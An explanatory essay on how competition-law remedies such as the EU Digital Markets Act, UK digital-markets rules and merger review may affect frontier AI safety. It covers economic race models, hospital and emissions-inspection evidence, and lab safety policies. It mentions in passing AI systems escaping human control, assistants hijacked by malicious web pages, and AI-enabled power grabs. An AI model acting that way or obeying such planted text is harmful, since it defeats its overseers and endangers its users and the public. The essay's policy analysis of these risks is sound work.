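# Competition law remedies and the safety of frontier AI

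## What competition authorities can order, and where AI safety comes in

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, limits what companies may do to avoid competing with one another. It bans cartels, restrains companies that dominate a market and lets public authorities block mergers. An authority or court that finds a problem can order a remedy, which changes who owns a business or how it behaves. Competition authorities now use these powers on artificial intelligence, mainly on the phones, cloud data centres, data and messaging apps that AI companies need to build their products and reach customers.

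AI safety is a separate field that deals with the harm AI systems could do through misuse, such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, or by escaping human control. No competition authority is responsible for preventing these harms. But an order that opens a phone to rival AI assistants, or loosens the ties between an AI company and its cloud supplier, can change who can test a model, how much its developer spends on precautions and how fast the developer thinks it has to move. The most relevant companies are the frontier labs, which develop the most capable general-purpose models.

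### The three classic triggers

Competition law traditionally gives an authority three grounds to step in.

| Ground | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements between companies | Sherman Act, section 1 | Article 101 of the EU treaty (TFEU) | Competition Act 1998, Chapter I |
| Monopolisation, or abuse of a dominant position | Sherman Act, section 2 | Article 102 of the same treaty | Competition Act 1998, Chapter II |
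| Mergers and acquisitions | Clayton Act, section 7 | Merger Regulation (139/2004) | Enterprise Act 2002 |

In the United States, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) share civil cases, and the FTC can also act against "unfair methods of competition" under its own statute. State attorneys general and private companies can sue too. An American authority usually has to persuade a judge to order a remedy. The European Commission and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) issue their own decisions, which courts can then review.

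The rule on agreements applies to companies that act together. As Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, American courts typically condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output without examining their effects. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Europe and Britain ban agreements that restrict competition but exempt those whose benefits meet set conditions. The CMA's guidance on agreements between competitors covers the British exemption. Two labs that agreed to hold back a dangerous model would have to comply with these rules, and US courts do not accept the argument that competition itself endangers the public.

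Being big is legal, but American law forbids the improper creation or maintenance of monopoly power, and European law forbids the abuse of a dominant position. The European Commission revised its approach to abuse in September 2026 in its *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026). According to the law firm White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines*, conduct breaks the rule if it departs from "competition on the merits" (roughly, winning customers with a better or cheaper product) and is capable of shutting rivals out. Dominance is unlikely but possible below a market share of 40%, according to Crowell & Moring's *European Commission publishes landmark guidelines on exclusionary abuses by dominant companies* (2026). For certain practices, such as exclusive dealing, the Commission presumes harm and the company has to rebut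 it. The guidelines bind only the Commission, as the Finnish Competition and Consumer Authority notes in *The Commission published guidelines on the assessment of abuse* (2026), although national courts may follow them.

In merger review, an authority asks whether a deal will give one company control or influence over another and whether competition will suffer as a result (in British terms, a "substantial lessening of competition"). Authorities have examined cloud companies' investments in AI labs on this basis. The Commission will apply new guidelines to deals notified from 1 January 2027, according to *New EU merger rules target "killer acquisitions" and market power threats* (The Brussels Times, 2026). The guidelines put more weight on innovation and, for the first time, cover takeovers in which the buyer may want to shut down a rival's unfinished technology.

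### Regimes that need no proof of abuse

Abuse cases take years. The competition scholars Stucke and Ezrachi argue in *Antitrust & AI supply chains* that enforcement that comes too late or relies mainly on fines will not restore competition, and that keeping a market open is far easier than reopening it. Europe and Britain have each built a regime on a similar idea.

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), or DMA, sets standing duties for "gatekeepers": companies that other businesses depend on to reach users. The law presumes that a company qualifies if it passes three tests:

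- it has annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, and offers the same service in at least three member states;
- that service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU;
- it has kept up those user numbers for three years.

The Commission can also designate a company as a gatekeeper if it does not meet the quantitative thresholds, after an investigation. The DMA covers services including operating systems, search engines, browsers, messaging, virtual assistants and cloud computing. AI models are not listed as a separate category, so the DMA can apply to a chatbot only if it fits one of the existing ones.

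A gatekeeper has six months from designation to comply with its duties. It must let users change the default assistant on its operating system, allow outside apps, and give other companies free access to the phone features that its own services use. It must also share search data with rival search engines on fair terms and connect its messaging service to those of other providers on request. If it is unclear what a duty requires, the Commission can issue a specification decision, a binding text on how one gatekeeper must comply. The Commission issues preliminary findings after three months and the decision after six, without finding a breach or imposing a fine. Its order on Google's Android phone system is one such decision. A gatekeeper that does not comply with its duties or with a specification decision can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, or 20% for a repeat offence.

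The UK tailors its rules to each company. Under the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* (2024), the CMA can designate a company as having "strategic market status" in a particular digital activity. According to the CMA's *How the UK's digital markets competition regime works*, the company must have turnover above £1 billion in the UK or £25 billion worldwide, market power that is "substantial and entrenched" looking five years ahead, and a position of strategic significance, for instance because many other firms rely on the activity to do business. An investigation takes about nine months, and a designation lasts five years. Designation alone changes little, apart from requiring the company to report larger mergers in advance. The CMA then has to write conduct requirements, each of which must be effective and no more onerous than necessary.

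The CMA designated Google in search, and Apple and Google in mobile platforms, in October 2025, as Macfarlanes describes in *The CMA's SMS investigations into Apple and Google*. It imposed its first three conduct requirements on Google's search business in June 2026. It is still consulting on several requirements for mobile platforms, where it is also monitoring the spread of AI and may act further, according to the CMA's *Promoting competition and innovation in digital markets*. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) would designate Microsoft for its business software, with a final ruling due by 13 February 2027. Possible targets include how Microsoft bundles its programs and how easily outside developers can connect to them, as Telecompaper reported in *CMA proposes Strategic Market Status designation for Microsoft* (2026). Both affect which AI assistant office workers find already installed.

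### Remedies, and which tools bind

A structural remedy changes ownership by requiring a company to sell a business or give up a shareholding. A behavioural remedy changes the company's conduct, and two kinds come up often in AI cases. An interoperability mandate requires the company to let others' products work with its system as well as its own products do. An access obligation requires it to supply an input such as data, computing or a distribution channel. A sale is drastic, but the remedy is largely complete once the sale closes. Behavioural remedies need monitoring for years, and an authority may appoint an independent person or firm, called a monitoring trustee, to do this.

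The two digital regimes differ in how soon they allow structural remedies. Under the DMA, the Commission can impose one only if the gatekeeper has systematically failed to comply and has also kept or strengthened its position. The law treats three adverse decisions in eight years as systematic non-compliance. The Commission may then also temporarily ban the gatekeeper from related acquisitions. On paper, the CMA can act sooner, because it can launch a "pro-competition intervention" against anything in a designated activity that harms competition, even if no one has broken a rule. Such an intervention can extend to requiring the company to sell part of its business, as Hausfeld notes in *UK Digital Markets Competition Regime now in force*.

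Structural and behavioural remedies bind once they are part of a final decision or judgment. Interim measures, which are temporary orders that preserve the existing situation during a case, are also binding. The DMA allows them only if the matter is urgent, users risk serious and irreparable damage, and the case looks sound at first sight. They are more routine in merger control. The CMA recently stopped the telecoms company BT from combining its operations with TalkTalk's while it examined their £400 million deal, as Law360 reported in *BT, TalkTalk Ordered To Pause Merger Amid CMA Probe*.

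Commitments are promises a company offers to settle a case, and they become binding once the authority formally adopts them. Apple and Google's voluntary promises to the CMA on app distribution have weaker backing, since they rely on the CMA's ability to impose a requirement if the companies break them.

A market study cannot force companies to change anything. The FTC, for example, can compel companies to hand over information and then publish what it learns, as it did with the partnerships between AI labs and cloud companies. Britain has a two-stage system, which RPC outlines in *The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* (2024). A market study comes first, and only the in-depth investigation that follows can end in an order.

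### From chip to phone

An AI product passes through a chain of markets, and an authority can intervene in any of them. By Stucke and Ezrachi's benchmark, each layer of a competitive chain would have several rivals, and no company would operate on more than one layer. The real chain falls well short of that benchmark.

At the top, Nvidia designs the leading AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. In *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI*, von Thun and Hanley (2024) estimate that each company held roughly 80–95% of its market for the most advanced chips in 2024. Nvidia also owns CUDA, the software developers use to program its chips, which makes it harder for them to switch to a competitor.

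Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead the market for cloud computing, the rented data centres in which labs train and run their models. Together they had about two-thirds of the market in 2024, with Google a distant third. In late 2026 the CMA was still monitoring Amazon's and Microsoft's conduct in cloud services.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest publicly available models. This layer is the most competitive of the four, although a new entrant needs huge amounts of computing power from the layers above. It also needs data, and companies that already run search engines or social networks have an advantage there.

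The last layer is distribution, which consists of the phones, apps, search pages and office programs through which people use a model. Apple and Google control the main phone operating systems, Google handles more than 90% of general searches in Britain, and Microsoft is strong in office software. Google is a leader in three of the four layers and also designs its own chips. A rival lab may therefore rent computing power from a company whose assistant it competes with, and also need that company's permission to appear on a phone.

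### The legal limit

None of the powers above exists to make AI safe. The DMA's stated purpose is "contestable and fair" digital markets. The Commission can update the duties without a new law, but only to address practices that limit contestability or are unfair. UK ministers can lengthen the list of permitted conduct requirements, but each requirement must still serve fair dealing, open choices, or trust and transparency. An authority that ordered a lab to undergo safety tests simply because its models were dangerous would exceed its powers, and the lab could challenge the order. To be lawful, a safety measure would have to serve a purpose set out in the law.

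AI safety can come in as an aspect of product quality. The CMA's *Merger Assessment Guidelines* include the range and quality of products, as well as their price, in the consumer's interest. The UK's data protection authority, the ICO, welcomed draft CMA guidance on digital markets that counts privacy and security as aspects of quality. On this reasoning, a merger that removed the most careful lab could harm consumers even if prices stayed flat. Von Thun and Hanley make a related argument, that weak competition leaves people with fewer products that put privacy and safety first. But quality is about what the customer gets, and a customer who uses a model to plan an attack may be satisfied with it. The quality argument is weakest for the worst dangers, because they fall on people who never bought the product.

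Safety can also justify a refusal. A dominant company may refuse a customer for an objective reason; the standard British example, in Ashurst's *Competition law investigations by UK authorities*, is a customer with a poor credit history. Under the DMA, gatekeepers may take measures to protect the integrity of the phone, operating system or assistant to which they must give access, and for messaging they may also protect security and privacy. The measures must be "strictly necessary and proportionate", and the gatekeeper must justify them. This exception covers a rival assistant that would expose the phone to malware. It is harder to apply to an assistant that would do the phone no harm but would tell its owner how to make a nerve agent. In that case, the Commission could use a separate clause to lift the duty to give access on grounds of public health or public security, but it could not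 use that clause to require testing.

Britain's equivalent is the "countervailing benefits exemption". A company that has apparently breached a conduct requirement is exempt if its conduct benefits users, those benefits outweigh the harm to competition, they could not arise without the conduct, the conduct is proportionate, and effective competition survives. The UK government gave Parliament the example of a company that bans an app and argues that the ban protects users' security. In both systems the company must prove its case. This is sensible, because a platform that wants to keep a rival out can usually think of a safety concern.

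Third, an authority can make safety a condition of access in the order itself. Under its *Digital Markets Competition Regime Guidance*, the CMA may consider a requirement's effects on "the safety or privacy of users" when it judges whether the requirement is proportionate. The measures a gatekeeper adopts under the DMA must comply with laws on cyber security and product safety. So an authority can open a phone to rival assistants and, in the same order, set out what an assistant must show before it gets access. The condition must relate to the access, though, so an authority could more easily defend a check for security holes than a general examination of the lab's research.

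Competition remedies otherwise affect AI safety only as a side effect. When an authority forces a sale or sets a deadline, the order may change a lab's precautions even if the authority gave no thought to AI safety. A good share of competition law's influence on AI safety probably works this way, and the authority has no general duty to measure it.

### Three channels

Three channels carry most of that influence, and they need separate names because one order can help in one and hurt in another.

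Evaluator access is the ability of people or bodies outside a lab's own teams to test its models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Competition authorities already have some of the powers this requires. Under the DMA, the Commission can demand access to algorithms and information about testing, and can appoint outside experts and auditors, but these powers are for checking compliance with the DMA.

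Safety investment is the money, computing power and staff time that a lab devotes to making its models safer, and the delay it accepts to do so. Felstead accepts that labs have some commercial reason to invest in safety if their customers demand it or the labs fear regulation, but worries that fierce competition distorts their decisions about how much to invest.

Race dynamics are the pressure on each developer to cut precautions because it expects rivals to move first. Every lab might prefer that all of them slow down, but none wants to do so alone. The Brookings Institution commentary *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) blames such a "race to the bottom" on the lack of common safety standards rather than on competition itself, and recommends enforceable standards alongside the antitrust cases.

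Suppose an authority finds that a phone company lets only its own AI assistant read the screen, send messages and make payments. It orders the company to give rival assistants the same access, free of charge, from 1 June, provided that an independent evaluator first tests each one for ways a malicious web page could hijack it. The evaluator can then examine systems that the labs had withheld from outside testing. The rival labs must pay for the tests and any repairs, so their safety investment rises, but the phone company now faces competition and may cut its own safety team to protect its margins. The common start date also gives a lab that expects its competitors to launch on 1 June a reason to spend two weeks instead of ten on internal checks of its next model, especially checks for dangers the evaluator doesn't test for. Based on the same finding about competition, the authority could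 instead admit each assistant whenever it passed, which might ease the rush or make it worse, depending on how much the labs valued being first.

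## Judging whether more competition makes AI development safer

Most competition remedies add rivals or strengthen existing ones, so anyone designing a remedy needs a view on how extra competition affects safety. Economists disagree about this, partly because they study different dangers. Those who model a race to build one very powerful system mostly find that more racers increase the danger, while those who study ordinary products often find that competition makes firms more careful. Nearly all the work on AI is theoretical, so its conclusions depend heavily on each model's assumptions.

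### A model of the race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of precaution *s* between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Precaution slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

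A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity". At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster. The maximum µ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When µ is large, a team gains little advantage by dropping its precautions.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone. In the simplest case, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Suppose one team cuts its precaution by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster whenever the team would have won anyway, which happens 1/*n* of the time. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

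*s* = µ / (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1.

With two labs, µ = 1 and *e* = 1, each lab chooses *s* = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. A lab that cut its precaution by a further 0.01 would gain 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 from winning more often and lose 0.01 × ½ = 0.005 from extra disasters, so it has no reason to make the cut. If a remedy brings in a third, equally matched lab, each lab expects to win only a third of the time, so the expected loss from the same cut falls to 0.0033 while the gain is still 0.005. All three labs then cut their precautions until *s* reaches one third, and the chance of disaster rises to 67%.

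Information changes the choices. If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it sets *s* = *x* / (*en* − *e* + 1), again up to 1, so weak teams gamble and strong ones take care. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader sets *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. That is as much precaution as the leader can afford before the runner-up finds it worthwhile to gamble its way past. Averaging over the possible capabilities, with µ = 1, gives these chances of disaster:

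| What each lab knows | Two labs, *e* = 1 | Three labs, *e* = 1 | Three labs, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 67% | 33% |
| Only its own | 67% | 75% | 63% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 75% | 53% |

Adding a third lab raises the danger in every row, but halving the enmity more than offsets the increase. This matters because a remedy can affect both the number of labs and the enmity between them. The danger is also lowest when the labs know nothing.

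Even in this model, adding teams sometimes lowers the risk. If capability matters a great deal (say µ = 6, with *e* = 0.5) and each team knows only its own, adding a third team cuts the risk from about 2.1% to 0.9%. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

### What later models changed

In the original model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. They studied two states rather than companies, and varied how "decisive" the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance improves the odds of winning. Danger generally rises with decisiveness, because cutting corners is worthwhile only if it is likely to change the result. They also revised the finding on information. Knowing a rival's capability is more dangerous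 than knowing only one's own in very decisive races, but safer in less decisive ones, because rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less.

Access obligations usually exist to help weaker rivals catch up, but research suggests that catching up can make AI development less safe. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that when rivalry is moderate, a state that is behind uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, reached a similar conclusion by studying the price of computing power. If making a system more capable also makes it much harder to keep safe, subsidies that bring two developers level encourage both to take fewer precautions. Subsidizing the stronger developer is then better for safety, because it can win while still taking precautions. Subsidizing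 the more careful lab often reduces safety unless that lab is much more careful than its rivals.

Jensen and colleagues also give a general condition under which cheaper computing reduces safety, which matters for any order that lowers cloud prices. Let α measure how well safety improves with computing power, β how well performance does, and θ how much harder each gain in performance makes safety. With identical developers, cheaper computing reduces safety if θ is greater than α/β. If safety and performance both grow with the square root of computing power, the threshold is θ = 1. A cloud regulator should therefore be concerned about a high θ, but nobody has measured θ for frontier models, so the regulator can't use the condition to tell whether lower prices would reduce safety.

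Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes how a breakthrough that makes AI systems safer at low cost can leave overall risk unchanged, because companies use the extra safety margin to build riskier, more capable systems. The breakthrough still reduces risk if companies are already pushing performance as far as they practically can.

Two models from 2026 deal with companies and market structure directly. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that when the industry's fixed total resources are split among more firms, the firms shift resources from safety to speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching their goal has negative expected value. In some settings, mergers improve welfare. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that competition can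 lead firms to deploy too early, in order to be first, or too late, because they wait for rivals to discover the dangers and bear the harm. Early deployment is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses illustrative numbers to compare three racing labs with labs under a common rule on how much computing power each may devote to research. The racing labs go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the rule, this takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 4%. The outcomes differ because each racing lab ignores the harm its speed does to the others and wants the commercial prize for arriving first. The prize accounts for about 65% of the gap in risk, averaged over the two orders in which one can remove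 these two forces. If full-speed development carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, the prize's share falls to 44%.

These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not a forecast. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would put half their computing power into research. Because the model was set up to produce fast racing, it can't be evidence that labs race that fast. Its result on the number of labs holds more generally. Given the same danger and prize, each extra lab makes the others less willing to wait.

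People seem to respond to rivals in roughly this way, at least in a game. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 participants played in pairs. Each player chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more but built up a risk of losing out at the end. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The researchers had predicted safer play at 90% than at 60%, but they didn't find it. An exploratory analysis found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and when they were behind. The effect of being behind is fragile, because its statistical significance depends on whether the analysis includes each player's first move. Every race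 had two players, so the experiment can't show the effect of adding a third.

### The case for more rivals

Models of AI races mostly leave out customers, who are the main reason to expect competition to help. A company that buys an AI model doesn't want it to insult clients or leak their data. If there is more than one supplier, the company can leave one that neglects this. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, list falling quality alongside rising prices as the standard harms of monopoly.

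*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses an AI supply chain in which one provider sells a model to several competing firms. In its example, the firms are travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers bad legal advice about cancellations, damaging the agencies' reputations. Both the provider and the agencies can spend money on making the model safer. The agencies spend more than would maximise the industry's joint profit, because each gains partly by taking customers from the others. With three firms selling moderately similar products (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), the formulas imply that a firm's return on extra safety is about 1.7 times the industry's.

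Adding firms doesn't necessarily raise spending on safety. In the same setting, going from two firms to three reduces each firm's return on safety by about 13%, because profits shrink. Total investment in safety rises with the number of firms only once there are enough of them for the provider's own safety work, which benefits them all, to become the dominant factor. The provider may also spend too little, since its customers keep part of the benefit. Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. The result also depends on the buyer bearing the loss from an accident, whereas a travel agency doesn't lose bookings because the model it uses could help a stranger make a pathogen.

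Having several developers also avoids a single point of failure. If every hospital relied on one model, a single flaw could disrupt them all, while a mixed market would keep some running, provided the models fail in different ways. But having more developers raises the risk of disasters that any one of them could inflict on everybody. In the main version of the model by Jensen and colleagues, each developer has its own independent chance of causing a disaster. If each has a 95% chance of avoiding one, the chance that they all avoid it is 86% with three developers and only 77% with five.

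Another argument for competition is that concentrated control of AI is dangerous in itself. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson et al., 2025) warns that a small group with exclusive access to very capable systems could use them to seize power. A merger that slowed the race could increase this danger, which none of the race models above includes. Someone who thinks a power grab is the more likely catastrophe can therefore accept the models' mathematics and still want more labs.

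For remedy designers, the most useful point is probably that the race in these models is fierce because the winner takes so much. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which concludes that even the threat of a shared disaster fails to restrain the racers, assumes that the winner takes everything. Competition law can make the prize smaller. If labs expect authorities to keep phones, clouds and office software open no matter which lab leads, they have less to lose by coming second, which means lower enmity in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. In that model, with µ = 1, three labs at half the enmity were safer than two at full enmity. Gan has a similar result for an ideal form of open source in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab can get ahead, so all of them slow to the coordinated pace. Real releases, however, are late and partial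 and also reach foreign rivals. A remedy that shrinks the prize would have to be credible years in advance, and competition authorities are not known for achieving that.

### Will the market concentrate anyway?

If AI is a natural monopoly, a remedy that adds rivals would raise the total cost of supply, because one firm could serve the whole market more cheaply than two. The legal scholar Tejas Narechania has argued that machine learning fits this description, and with Ganesh Sitaraman has called for regulation on that basis. Training a model is expensive but answering a question with it is cheap, so a firm's average cost keeps falling as it gains customers. Those customers also supply data that can improve the model, which attracts more customers.

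Goldstein and Salib disagree, arguing that training costs are small enough relative to the market to leave room for several firms. Training GPT-5 cost perhaps $1 billion, against roughly $5 billion a year to run OpenAI's models and $13 billion in expected revenue for 2025. Imitators can also follow cheaply. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, and in late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a better model for just over $5 million, excluding earlier research. The data advantage has weakened too, because labs now improve models mainly by having them practise on problems with checkable answers, for which user data matters little. Finally, customers have different tastes, and many will pay for more than one model.

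The essay makes a good case on prices and capabilities. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (chunks of text) for o3 when it released the model in April 2025, and $1.25 for the stronger GPT-5 in August. However, the essay covers only the market for models and sets aside chips, cloud computing and companies that operate at several levels, where many of the likely remedies would apply. Its evidence of quality is benchmark scores, which measure what models can do, not how carefully labs handle them. Goldstein and Salib are sympathetic to slowing AI because of existential risk but treat it as a separate question from market power.

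If trailing labs can match the frontier within about six months, as the essay argues, blocking a merger to preserve one more leading lab adds little competition, and allowing the merger does little to slow the race. Short leads might make the race less intense, because there is less to win, or more intense, because firms must constantly renew their leads. If market power does appear, the essay advises doing nothing for now, arguing that a few leading firms with temporary profits are good for innovation. Someone who fears fast innovation could draw a very different conclusion from the same facts.

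### Car inspectors and hospitals

Other industries offer data on whether competition makes companies careful. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder et al., 2013) examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests from more than 11,000 private inspection facilities. Facilities with more competitors nearby passed cars more often, and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. The study is observational and finds only an association, but the mechanism is plausible because drivers want their cars to pass and the pollution harms other people.

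*Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) found the opposite in English hospitals. A 2006 reform gave patients more choice of hospital, while the government fixed the price of each treatment. The researchers compared hospitals with many potential competitors nearby and hospitals with few, before and after the reform. Deaths fell more where competition was stronger, and spending did not rise. A 10% drop in market concentration cut the death rate within 30 days of a heart attack by about 3%.

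An earlier English reform, in the 1990s, let hospitals negotiate prices with the bodies that bought care for patients. Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008), in *Competition and Quality*, found higher heart-attack death rates where competition was stronger. Waiting times, which buyers could easily see, improved. Hospitals seem to have competed on visible measures like this while economising on aspects of care that buyers didn't notice.

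Fixed prices can't be the whole explanation, because regulators also restricted what many inspection facilities could charge. When firms can't compete on price, they compete on whatever else customers want, so it matters whether customers want safety. Patients want it because their own lives are at risk, but drivers whose cars would fail an emissions test don't want a strict inspection. It also matters whether buyers can see quality and whether anyone enforces a minimum standard. Emissions inspectors had a legal standard to apply, but the drivers paying them wanted them to ignore it.

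AI resembles the hospitals for some risks and the inspection garages for others. A business that uses an AI assistant suffers when the assistant makes things up or a malicious web page hijacks it, and the business will often find out. Competition can therefore plausibly reduce those failures, although labs compete hard on price, and the hospitals lowered quality when they did the same. Loss of control and help with weapons harm outsiders, and customers can't observe how thoroughly a lab has tested for them. Some customers even prefer fewer refusals. AI is therefore closer to the garages on the worst risks, and there is little reason to expect more competition alone to make labs more careful about them.

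### What the labs have done under pressure

There is little direct evidence from AI labs. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models for dangerous abilities. Testers of GPT-4 had six months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. The testing could be both more efficient and rushed, because software can run a fixed set of questions overnight, but people still need time to think of new ways a model might fail.

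Spending is harder to track, because labs don't publish comparable safety budgets. Gan assumes that 5% of computing power goes to safety. In July 2023, OpenAI made an unusually specific pledge to give a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of very advanced AI. It disbanded the team less than a year later. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* notes that several safety researchers left leading labs in 2024, complaining that commercial deadlines were taking precedence over safety. Their complaints fit the race models, but people also leave companies over management and strategy, and nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done with fewer rivals.

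The labs' own safety policies show more clearly that a rival's conduct can affect a lab's safety requirements. Under its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, OpenAI might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 contained a similar provision, on the grounds that Anthropic would add little to a danger a rival had already created.

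That reasoning is sensible for one company but worrying for the industry, because if every lab may relax its safeguards once another has done so, the least careful developer can set the standard for the rest. When designing a remedy, how careful a new entrant is may therefore matter more than the number of labs. One careless developer at the frontier could, in principle, trigger these clauses at all the others.

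On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, the accord commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits but includes no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Audits may still reduce risk by making the labs put more effort into safety.

### Questions to put to a proposed remedy

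The designer should first ask where the remedy adds competitors. If an order lets more companies build products on existing models, it adds sellers downstream, where Tsoy's results apply and the likely harms are ones that customers notice. If it enables another company to train a frontier model, it adds a competitor to the race to develop such models. A downstream remedy can also affect that race, because a lab that gains access to millions of phones also gains revenue, which it may spend on a larger training run. The designer therefore needs to estimate how much of the revenue would go into frontier development, and whether the order would help a lagging lab catch up with the leader or only keep it in business.

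The assessment also depends on whether buyers can observe safety and would pay for it, which varies by risk. Buyers may do both for protection against hijacked assistants and leaked data, especially if they are large companies with security teams, and publishing test results could help smaller buyers. Better information helps less with biological weapons or loss of control, because the harm falls on people other than the buyer. Anyone who claims that a remedy will "improve quality" should specify which of these risks it would reduce.

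Another question is whether there is a binding safety floor, meaning a minimum standard that someone can enforce against every developer the remedy helps. A competition authority generally can't create one, so it has to look for an existing one. Felstead points to the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. A voluntary accord without penalties doesn't count. One careful lab doesn't count either, because in Gan's model its rivals only partly slow down when it holds back.

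The effect of a minimum safety standard also depends on what it requires. Tsoy finds that minimum standards raise investment in safety, though very strict ones can drive firms out of the market. Gan finds that making every lab devote 25% of its computing power to safety would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%, a much smaller reduction than a common limit on research would bring. A standard that covers only security testing will catch hijacked assistants but do little to change the race between labs.

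Safety gives little reason to hold back a remedy that only adds downstream sellers, provided buyers can judge the relevant risks and the law sets a minimum safety standard. If a remedy would create another frontier developer where buyers can't see the worst risks and no law sets a minimum standard, its designer should look for another way to fix the same competition problem. One is often available, such as stopping the leader from tying up distribution, which improves the position of the developer in second place without adding another frontier developer.

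## Reviewing partnerships between AI labs and cloud companies

Independent labs have rarely been able to fund frontier models with money from ordinary investors, so they have turned to cloud companies. The cloud company invests billions, the lab promises to spend much of the money on that company's computing, and the two share technology and revenue. Microsoft and OpenAI began such a partnership in 2019, and Amazon and Google each have one with Anthropic. In terms of the race models, these deals added competitors at the frontier. They also gave Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which build their own AI models, some influence over two of their main rivals.

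A competition authority must first decide whether the law allows it to review a partnership. Most European and British reviews so far have ended at this step.

### When a stake and a computing contract count as a merger

British merger law covers influence well short of outright ownership. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) distinguishes three levels of control: a controlling interest, "de facto control" (the ability to determine a company's commercial policy without a majority of the votes) and "material influence" (the ability to affect that policy, for instance by blocking proposals). Acquiring any of these can count as a merger, and so can moving up a level. The CMA looks at loans and supply contracts as well as votes and board seats. A computing contract can confer material influence if it makes the lab dependent on its supplier, according to the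 CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024).

The deal must also pass a size test. In 2024, a deal passed if the lab had UK turnover above £70 million, or if the two companies together supplied at least 25% of some product or service in the UK. Parliament raised the turnover figure to £100 million from January 2025 and added a third route for large companies that buy into small ones. This route applies if one company supplies at least 33% of a product or service in the UK and has UK turnover above £350 million, and the other has a link to the UK, such as customers there. The CMA has four months to open an in-depth investigation into a completed deal, starting from the later of completion and the date the material facts became public.

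The EU can review a partnership under its Merger Regulation only if the cloud company gains "control" of the lab, meaning the possibility of exercising decisive influence over it on a lasting basis. A minority investor usually has control if it can veto the budget, the business plan or the choice of senior managers. A veto over changes to its own share rights isn't enough. Long supply contracts can contribute to control, usually in combination with a shareholding, if they make the lab economically dependent. Under the main size test, the companies also need combined worldwide turnover above €5 billion, and at least two of them need more than €250 million each in the EU. In June 2024 Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, announced that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI, which ended the question of an EU merger review.

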